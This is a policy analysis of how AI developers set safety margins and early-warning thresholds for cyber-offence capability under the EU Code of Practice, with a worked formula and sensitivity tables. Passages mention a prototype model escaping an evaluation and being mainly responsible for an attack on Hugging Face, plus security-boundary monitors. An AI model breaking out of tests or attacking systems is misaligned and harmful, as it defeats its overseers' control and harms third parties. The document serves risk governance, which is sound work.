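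OpenAI also changed how staff must respond to alerts. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the on-call teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false positive. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the work. If this rule had been in force on 27 June and the alert had counted as such a breach, staff would have been expected to pause the evaluation unless they could show in that time that the alert was a false positive.

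## The safety margin in the EU's code of practice

OpenAI wrote its 30-minute rule itself and can change it. Developers that offer the most advanced models in the European Union also have a legal duty to assess and reduce severe risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is the official guide to meeting that duty, and it calls for a safety margin. Its safety and security chapter lists what the margin must allow for but does not specify how wide it should be.

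### A voluntary code for a binding duty

The duty comes from the EU's AI Act and applies to models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that this includes any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald chaired the drafting of the chapter, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). They and their vice-chairs assumed that the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

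Signing the code is optional, and a company can show that it complies with the Act in another way (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that X signed only the safety and security chapter and that Meta did not sign.

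The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, test models itself and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office prefers to start with technical discussions, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains.

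The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the requests covered issues such as security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) led with the questioning on 24 November.

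Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts question how far the office's powers extend when a model escapes from a test. The code covers a model's whole life, including development, but a signatory's main report on a model is due only when it goes on the market. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, so the company might never have had to report a safety margin for it.

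### From risk tiers to a decision

The rules, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, require a signatory to first define "systemic risk tiers" for each risk it has identified. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, though they may also reflect estimated risk or how the model tends to behave. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. For some risks, a signatory may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable, but not for cyber offence, one of four risks every signatory must assess.

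These rules are stricter than the companies' own frameworks in two ways. OpenAI's framework has no cyber level above Critical, which GPT-6 Astra reached in September, so OpenAI needs a new, higher tier to follow the code. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, so Anthropic has to define its cyber tiers in another document.

The developer then tests the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must include the safety margin in this decision. If the risk is unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so "soon", the developer has to act before it continues developing, selling or using the model. It might add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model, and must then reassess the risk. The duty to act on a risk that is still acceptable serves the same purpose as a yellow line, although the code does not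 define "soon".

The code does not require a separate yellow line, however. Google could present its alert threshold as part of its margin, and OpenAI could argue that its margin consists of treating a model as High whenever it cannot rule out that the model has reached that level.

### What the margin must allow for

The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and allow for three kinds of uncertainty. One is that the source of the risk may change, such as when a model becomes more capable after its assessment. Signatories must update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if new tools or a larger computing budget materially change what a model can do. The margin therefore has to cover any new capabilities users might discover between updates.

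Another is weakness in the assessment itself, for which the code's examples are under-elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The second example is useful because it takes a developer's past mistakes into account. If its last three models each turned out to be twice as capable as its tests had indicated, the developer has good reason to assume the next one will too.

The margin must also allow for safeguards that attackers bypass or disable. The flood example left this out by assuming that the barriers would hold once they were up. At Astra's tested refusal rate of 91.5%, 8.5% of disallowed cyber requests get through. If better attacks cut the refusal rate to 83%, twice as many would get through. A yellow line based only on a hacking score would not reflect this change, because the model's hacking ability would be the same.

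Other parts of the chapter affect how wide the margin has to be. Testers must at least match the elicitation that relevant attackers could manage, which should reduce the shortfall. If a developer can't find a qualified outside evaluator, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, so in effect it needs a wider margin.

A second margin applies to models that a developer wants to exempt from much of this work. The developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher on quick benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer must allow for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". This test is demanding if applied with statistical rigor. If two models each solve about half the tasks, measuring the difference between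 them to within five percentage points would take roughly 770 tasks per model, assuming independent results. Fewer tasks would be enough if both models attempted the same ones, but 40 would still be a small sample.

### Estimating when the next tier will arrive

Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. They must describe, in general terms, the safeguards each tier would require.

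Together, these duties act as a lead-time rule, because a developer that knows which safeguards it must build and roughly when it will need them can work out when to start. The early end of the forecast matters more than the middle for that decision. Suppose a developer sees a 10% chance of reaching the next cyber tier within four months and a 50% chance within nine, and the safeguards take six months to build. If it plans around the nine-month estimate and starts in three months, there is an even chance that it will reach the tier before the safeguards are ready. Even if it starts today, that chance is more than 10%.

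The code does not require developers to estimate how long the safeguards will take, although they cannot do the calculation without that estimate. The forecasts can also go out of date. A signatory must review its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in six months, so if a developer relied on the annual review alone, its models could move up a tier between reviews.

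### What the code leaves open

The chapter gives no minimum size for the margin, no method for calculating it and no common scale, though it does use numbers elsewhere. Developers must protect their models' weights against attackers including a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The chapter also suggests that at least 20 working days is suitable for most model evaluations.

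Without a common scale, nobody can compare margins. One developer might report a gap of 15 percentage points on a hacking test, another a factor of six in effective compute, and a third the three months until its next test. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the factor of six is worth about nine months, which is wider than the third developer's margin. Converting the 15 points into months requires knowing how fast scores on that test are rising.

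GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* describes the same problem in biology, where developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. It also finds that evaluations less consistently cover programmes that give trusted users special access. That gap would matter for cyber too, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all given selected defenders early or less restricted access to their models.

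The code requires a developer's report on each model to include "details of the safety margins incorporated" and the foreseeable conditions under which the case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. METR's *Safety Security Framework*, a template that companies can adapt, lists "appropriate safety margins to account for uncertainty" among the grounds for judging a risk, but does not specify their size. That wording might be enough for a general framework, but not for the model report. The AI Office receives this report without redactions, except those that national security laws require. The public gets at most a summary, which need not mention the margin.

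### How company frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (December 2025), assessed the published frameworks of twelve companies. It scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, giving quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

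The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best framework on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Risk analysis and evaluation matters most for a yellow line because it covers how much risk a company will tolerate and how it turns that tolerance into measurable thresholds. It has the lowest ceiling of the four, so companies can learn less from one another here than in governance. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities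 could appear unexpectedly, but a company can't set a margin until it has decided how much risk it will tolerate.

The scores are a limited guide to compliance with the code because the researchers compared the frameworks with established practice in other industries, not with the code's requirements. They gave credit for making a commitment rather than for its quality, and they acknowledge that scoring involved judgement and that companies may do more or less than they write down. Anthropic and Google have since revised their frameworks, though neither quantified a cyber threshold.

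American state laws are less demanding about safety margins. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. New York's RAISE Act also relies on safety plans that developers write themselves. Neither law requires a safety margin, so a developer that doesn't promise one can't be fined because its margin is too narrow.

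### Should regulators set a minimum?

The best argument for letting developers set the size of the margin is that tests become outdated too quickly for a fixed number. If the code had required a margin of 15 points on Cybench in July 2025, the rule would have been useless by the following April, when a model solved every challenge. The chapter's chairs suggested reviewing the code about every two years. If the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 34-fold between reviews. Developers also know their own testing schedules and how long their safeguards take to build, which regulators can only learn from them. A badly chosen number can also give false comfort, as Anthropic found when it could not tell whether its sixfold buffer existed.

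However, a developer that chooses the test, the threshold and the margin can make almost any model pass, and has a financial reason to do so. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the office is enforcing the rules using definitions that still come partly from the companies and are hard to compare. The office also has few people to challenge those definitions. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff, whereas the code's chairs had wanted 100 in the AI safety unit alone.

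Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would reveal such choices without prescribing them. For safety margins, this could mean that developers publish the scale, the assumed rate of progress and the allowance for each kind of uncertainty. This would take developers little effort and let outsiders spot implausible assumptions, but a developer could still openly choose too narrow a margin.

A minimum expressed in months would be firmer, and it would not go out of date each time a test did. The AI Office could require the margin to cover at least the time a developer needs to build its safeguards. Developers might underestimate that time, but the office could compare their estimates with how long earlier safeguards took. It would also have to publish a common growth rate for converting months into test results, or developers could choose low rates to narrow their margins. Some companies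 would probably treat the minimum as a target, but even that would be an improvement for any company whose margin is now narrower.

The Commission may be able to do much of this without rewriting the code. In October it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret another vague part of the chapter. The report includes a detailed checklist for deciding who in a company is responsible for which risks. A similar checklist for the safety margin could define "appropriate" while leaving developers free to choose and replace their tests.

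## Deriving a cyber yellow line step by step

The EU's code leaves developers to work out the size of the safety margin. The arithmetic is simple if they measure everything in doublings of the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. First, though, someone has to decide what length of task represents a red line such as "automates attacks on hardened targets", which is harder than the arithmetic. Developers then start at the red line and subtract the growth expected during the lead time, the elicitation shortfall, and an allowance for error.

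### From an attack to a test score

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) show how a developer could argue that a model is too weak at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk. They break that claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to test. They begin with a scenario that specifies an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In their example, someone with technical skills but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.

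The developer then picks proxy tests for the scenario, here one set of capture-the-flag exercises on finding vulnerabilities and another on exploiting them. The pass mark is based on human skill levels, so the safety case fails if the model lifts the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier up. Goemans and colleagues suggest starting with the scenarios that require the least skill, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

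They also list ways the argument could fail. A developer might choose tasks its model happens to do badly on. Scores on separate tasks might not reflect what the model can do when it combines skills. A state might fine-tune the model on a private collection of vulnerabilities that the testers have never seen. For weak elicitation, they propose "sufficiently conservative capability thresholds", which amounts to a safety margin, but they don't say how large it should be. They treat each claim as either true or false and leave probabilities to later work, because they thought a numerical risk threshold would suggest more rigour than anyone could deliver in 2024.

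Jackson and colleagues object to such yes-or-no cut-offs and propose a Bayesian network instead, a diagram in which each node is a variable with a probability for each of its states and each arrow shows how one variable affects another. They sketch one for phishing, with nodes for how convincing the model's messages are, how well it tailors them to the victim, and how much of the campaign it automates. Some of the evidence comes from experiments, including one in which a fully automated AI system got 54% of recipients to click, as many as human experts did, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. When a new result changes one node, software recalculates the others, including the probability that the risk has become intolerable.

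An analyst can also vary one input at a time to see which changes raise that probability most. Jackson and colleagues suggest using the results to set "intermediate limits or sub-thresholds" below the red line, which would be yellow lines with a reason behind them. But they don't fill in the probabilities for their own phishing example, and they warn that there may not be enough data. A scale of task length suits break-ins better than it suits phishing, where the danger depends on how many people click the email, not on how long it took to write.

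Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did fill in the numbers, for nine attack scenarios. Murray and several of the co-authors work at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. They calculate the expected yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. The chance of success is itself a product:

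P(attack) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × …

The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The probabilities of success at each step multiply, so modest help at every step has a large combined effect. Raising an attacker's chance at each of five steps from 80% to 90% raises the chance of completing all five from 33% to 59%.

To connect these probabilities to tests, Murray and colleagues asked experts how likely an attacker would be to complete a given step with a model that could solve Cybench tasks up to a certain difficulty. They ranked the tasks by how long the fastest human team had taken to solve them. A developer could use the resulting curve to find the task length at which the damage exceeds what it is willing to tolerate. Koessler and colleagues had recommended this order in 2024, starting with a limit on harm and using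 it to find the capability threshold.

### How uncertain the link is

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts covered one scenario, ransomware against a small company. Their work took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts.

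When the AI and the human experts estimated the same scenario, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Their estimates of how much AI increased the total risk could differ more than tenfold. The human experts disagreed most about quantities when the tasks were hardest, which is where a red line is likely to be. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

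A tenfold disagreement about damage matters less when harm rises steeply with capability. If damage doubles each time task length doubles, a tenfold error in the damage moves the red line by 3.3 doublings, so a line at 40 hours could belong at four hours or at 400. If damage rises tenfold with each doubling, the same error moves the line by only one doubling. A red line is therefore easiest to place just before a bottleneck, where a small gain in skill would allow much more harm.

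A commenter on SaferAI's summary doubted that multiplying many narrow estimates was worth the effort, and thought asking experts directly about total damage would be more accurate. If an attack became very profitable, many more criminals would try it, and defenders would spend more to stop them. SaferAI's calculation misses both effects because it treats the factors as independent and holds defences constant. A SaferAI author accepted those limitations but replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a detailed model shows where they disagree.

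The red line depends on total yearly damage, which the commenter's method would probably estimate better because it does so directly. But a direct estimate gives testers nothing to measure. SaferAI wants to use direct estimates to correct the detailed ones. It has not yet compared its models with real incidents.

Most attack scenarios have no such model. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* notes that few published models explain how AI hacking skills might cause harm, and adds one for data-destroying worms like WannaCry and NotPetya. The tests are also incomplete, because a 40-hour task on an unguarded network is easier than a 40-hour task on a guarded one. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that AI models have become too capable for simpler test settings and that testers now need to include active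 defenders, although such tests cost much more and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

For now, a red line such as "tasks that take an expert 40 hours" is partly a convention, but a developer can still calculate with it.

### The formula

On a scale of doublings, the yellow line is

y = r − L/d − s − z × σ

- **y** is the yellow line, as a score on the developer's routine test.
- **r** is the red line, defined by what a determined attacker could get from the model.
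- **L** is the lead time in months.
- **d** is the doubling time in months.
- **s** is the elicitation shortfall in doublings, so a twofold shortfall is 1 and a fourfold one is 2.
- **σ** is the combined error in doublings, expressed as one standard deviation.
- **z** is the number of standard deviations the developer wants to be protected against.

Both y and r are logarithms to base 2 of a task length in hours. To avoid logarithms, add up the three subtracted terms, call the total m, and divide:

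yellow line in hours = red line in hours ÷ 2^m

Suppose the red line is at 40-hour tasks. Tests run every two months and safeguards take six, so the lead time is eight months. The time horizon doubles every four months, routine tests show half of what an attacker could achieve, and the combined error is half a doubling. The developer wants 95% confidence that the warning will come early enough. Only errors that would make the warning too late matter, so z is the one-sided value, 1.645, rather than the two-sided 1.96.

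| Part of the margin | Calculation | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Growth during the lead time | 8 ÷ 4 | 2.0 |
| Elicitation shortfall | Twofold | 1.0 |
| Error | 1.645 × 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Safety margin | | 3.8 |

Two to the power of 3.8 is about 14, so the yellow line is at 40 ÷ 14, or about 2.8 hours. More than half of this large margin is growth that the developer expects to happen while it prepares.

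METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are behind the leaders, uses two related numbers. A "hazardous capability indicator" is the best estimate of the score a model at the red line would get. In this example it would be 20 hours, since the routine test shows only half of the model's ability. An "early warning threshold" is a score below which the developer is confident that the model has not reached the red line. With the allowance for error, that would be 11.3 hours.

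Neither of METR's numbers includes lead time. A developer needs its safeguards ready by the time a model scores 11.3 hours, so it has to start building them two doublings earlier, at 2.8 hours.

### Which assumptions move the line

Each row below changes one assumption in the example and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Margin in doublings | Yellow line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 2.8 hours |
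| Safeguards ready in one month | 2.6 | 6.7 hours |
| Doubling time of 4.7 months | 3.5 | 3.5 hours |
| Doubling time of three months | 4.5 | 1.8 hours |
| Doubling time of two months | 5.8 | 42 minutes |
| Tests every six months | 4.8 | 1.4 hours |
| Sevenfold shortfall | 5.6 | 48 minutes |
| Combined error of one doubling | 4.6 | 1.6 hours |

The row with the sevenfold shortfall uses the gap AISI found between small and large token budgets. This shortfall lowers the yellow line almost as much as halving the doubling time does, so a developer that tests on a small budget needs a very low line.

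Better elicitation raises the yellow line but hardly delays when a model reaches it, because the models' scores rise too. If a developer closes a sevenfold elicitation gap, the line and the model's score both rise sevenfold, so the model reaches the line on about the same day. Better elicitation does reduce error, because the developer no longer has to guess the size of the gap. Faster safeguards give the developer more time. If it can put them in place in one month instead of six, it can wait five months longer before it has to act, which should also mean fewer false alarms.

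The six-month row is close to what METR's template allows. The template requires a full evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months. A developer that relied only on the six-month rule would have to set its yellow line half as high as if it tested every two months.

### Current models are past this line

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February 2026, had a 50% chance of completing tasks of roughly three hours with a budget of two million tokens, according to The Decoder's account of the Lyptus Research study. Under the example's assumptions, both models had just crossed the yellow line.

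By July, the strongest models were much closer to the red line. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a joint assessment by AISI and CAISI in which the best closed models completed The Last Ones, a 32-step, 20-hour cyber range, six or seven times in ten. If that one range were typical of 20-hour tasks, the models were less than one doubling short of 40 hours and would have reached that length by about November.

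An alarm in February would then have given roughly nine months' notice, one month more than the example requires. This only weakly supports the formula, because the red line was invented for the example and a single range with no defenders can't establish a time horizon. GPT-6 Astra may also have passed 40 hours by September.

A developer that finds its model already past the line can turn the formula round to see how much time is left:

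months left = d × (r − h − s − z × σ)

Here h is the model's latest routine score, again as a logarithm. A score of three hours leaves 7.7 months, enough time for safeguards that take six months. The developer is still on time at any score up to four hours because the yellow line allows for a two-month wait between tests. At six hours only 3.7 months remain, and at ten hours about three weeks.

If the safeguards will take longer to prepare than the time left, the developer has to shorten the preparation or gain more time. It can release the model only to vetted defenders at first, which takes weeks rather than months to arrange, and finish the filters before wider release. It can also postpone the next training run. Under a stricter rule in METR's template, a developer stops further frontier development if it can't confirm within four weeks of starting an evaluation that its security matches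 the model's capabilities.

New evidence can justify recalculating the line with a longer doubling time or a smaller shortfall. A developer should make such changes between tests, before it knows which answer would suit it, because once a model has crossed the line, it is tempting to adjust these numbers until the model is back below it.

The yellow line is no longer useful for a model past 11.3 hours. The developer should treat the red line as crossed and set a new yellow line for the next, more serious level of harm.

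Developers also can't count on rivals to stay behind while they prepare. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it expected that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that within weeks, GPT-5.5 completed the same 32-step attack in two of ten runs, compared with three for Mythos Preview. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, completed it in one of ten attempts in the July assessment. A safeguard that depends on exclusive access may therefore stop working long before the developer planned.

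### Combining the errors

The error of half a doubling in the example could come from four sources, each with a standard deviation of a quarter of a doubling: the test score, the estimate of the shortfall, the growth forecast, and the schedule for the safeguards. An error of that size would mean finishing the safeguards a month late, or a doubling time of about 3.6 months instead of four.

Independent errors partly cancel, so their squares add up, not the errors themselves:

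σ = √(0.25² + 0.25² + 0.25² + 0.25²) = 0.5

Adding the four directly gives a full doubling and lowers the yellow line from 2.8 hours to 1.6. That would be right if all four always went wrong together. If they are independent, a developer that adds them directly thinks it has 95% confidence but has about 99.95%, and the extra margin causes more false alarms.

Assuming that the errors are completely independent is also optimistic, because a new training method could both speed up growth and make old tests miss more of what a model can do. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.3, the combined error would be 0.69 doublings and the yellow line would be 2.3 hours.

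The calculation so far treats the 40-hour red line as exact. If it is an estimate with a standard deviation of one doubling, the combined error rises to 1.1 doublings and the yellow line falls to 1.4 hours. Uncertainty about the red line would then account for four-fifths of the variance, so a developer would gain more from a better risk model than from a larger set of test tasks.

A team can also easily count the same error twice. Suppose it sets its line at 2.8 hours, with the test error already inside the margin, and then sounds the alarm whenever the upper end of a model's error bar touches the line. With a test error of a quarter of a doubling, the alarm would go off at a score of 2.1 hours. The team should instead compare the model's best-estimate score with the line. Using the upper end of the error bar suits a line that contains no allowance for error, such as the Shanghai laboratory's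 40% on Cybench. Testers would make the same mistake with the shortfall s if they adjusted a model's score upwards for weak elicitation and then compared it with a line that already includes s.

### When growth comes in jumps

The term L/d is based on the assumption that ability grows at a steady rate. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* tested this by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. The index had risen roughly in a straight line since early 2025, but Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

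At a doubling time of four months, a seven-month jump equals 1.75 doublings, more than twice the example's total allowance for error. Suppose a model scores just under 2.8 hours, which triggers no alarm. On trend, its successor two months later should score four hours, but if it is seven months ahead of the trend, it scores about 13. The developer would learn at the same time that it should have started building safeguards and that it already needed them finished.

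A jump of this size also undermines the 95% confidence level. A z of 1.645 gives that level only if errors are normally distributed, which makes large surprises very rare. If the developer knows the typical size of the errors but not the shape of their distribution, the worst case requires a z of 4.36, by Cantelli's inequality. The yellow line would then be at 1.1 hours.

It seems better to keep the line where steady growth puts it than to subtract another 1.75 doublings as a standing allowance for jumps. That would put the line at 50 minutes, a level the leading models passed long ago, so it would give no warning. For the occasional model that jumps past the whole margin, it seems better to prepare measures that can be put in place within days, such as holding back a release or limiting it to vetted users.

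### How weak tests delay the alarm

The formula treats the elicitation shortfall as a fixed amount, though a real set of tests might detect a capability promptly in one model and miss it in the next. In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) offer a way to calculate how this variation affects a warning. They place dangers on a single scale and assume that tests detect each level at some rate. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level any test has detected. They also assume that tests can miss a capability but never report one that isn't there.

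If the detection rate is a constant k, the chance that the evaluator has noticed a crossing after the model has grown by a further amount g is

P(noticed) = 1 − e^(−k × g)

Bova and colleagues compared two sets of tests, one with four times the detection rate of the other. Capability rose one step at a time on a scale from 0 to 10, with the danger threshold at 5. On average, the stronger tests detected the crossing after half a step and the weaker ones after one and a half steps. The weaker tests missed it entirely in just under 10% of cases.

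They then supposed that evaluators had built few tests above level 6, just past the threshold. The chance of missing the crossing rose to about 10% for the stronger tests and 40% for the weaker. When they moved the threshold up to where tests were scarce, both sets missed it more than 80% of the time. The numbers are illustrative, but the reason for them applies generally. Harder tests can still catch a model that the tests near the threshold missed, provided someone has built them.

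The results correspond to detection rates of 2 per step for the stronger set of tests and 0.5 for the weaker set. If one step is treated as one doubling of the time horizon, these rates can be applied to the yellow line at 2.8 hours. The tests have to catch the model before its true time horizon reaches ten hours, because only the two doublings of lead time remain after that. They therefore have 1.8 doublings, from 2.8 to ten hours, to do so. The stronger set would miss the model about 3% of the time and the weaker set about 40%.

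In this model, the average underestimate settles at 1/k, so the twofold shortfall in the worked example corresponds to a detection rate of k = 1. At that rate, the warning would come late 16% of the time instead of 5%, because the underestimate varies so much from one AI model to the next. To bring this back to 5%, the developer would have to lower the line to an hour and a quarter. The developer shouldn't also subtract s, since the detection rate already accounts for the same failures.

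A developer can also raise the detection rate by adding tasks, and it needs them above the yellow line as well as around it. In this example, that means tasks ranging from about three hours to 40. Long tasks are the most expensive to build, so a team short of money will tend to leave them until last.

### Choosing the level of confidence

There is nothing special about 95%. The right level of confidence depends on how much a miss would cost compared with a false alarm. Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm, and suppose that at a certain score there is a probability p that waiting would lead to a miss. Waiting then costs p × M on average, while acting costs (1 − p) × F. The two are equal when

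p = F ÷ (F + M)

The developer should place the yellow line where p reaches this value. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the line falls at p = 1/20, which gives the 95% used in the worked example. Other ratios move the line as follows.

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Accepted chance of a miss | z | Yellow line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0 | 5.0 hours |
| 4 times | 20% | 0.84 | 3.7 hours |
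| 19 times | 5% | 1.645 | 2.8 hours |
| 99 times | 1% | 2.33 | 2.2 hours |
| 999 times | 0.1% | 3.09 | 1.7 hours |

Going from 19 times to 999 times lowers the line by less than one doubling, so people who disagree widely about how bad a cyber catastrophe would be can still agree roughly on where to put the line. Debating the doubling time would be more useful. This holds only while the combined error is small, because z multiplies that error. With an error of two doublings, the same change would lower the line by almost three doublings.

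The cost of a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers, so one red line can justify several yellow lines. Suppose a miss would cost $1 billion. If crossing the yellow line only means starting work on filters early, at a cost of $10 million, a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm and the line belongs at about 2.2 hours. If crossing it means withdrawing a product, at a cost of $500 million, a miss costs only twice as much and the line belongs at 4.3 hours. A developer could adopt both lines, starting work on filters at the lower one and withdrawing the product at the higher one.

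A regulator may want more confidence than any single company does. If five developers each accept a 5% chance of a miss, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one misses is 23%. Developers also bear most of the losses from a false alarm, through delayed products and lost sales, while the victims of an attack bear most of the losses from a miss. If a miss does 19 times as much damage as a false alarm, but the developer would bear only a fifth of the damage from a miss, it will act as though the ratio were about 4 to 1. That raises its yellow line from 2.8 hours to 3.7 and gives up about a month and a half of warning.
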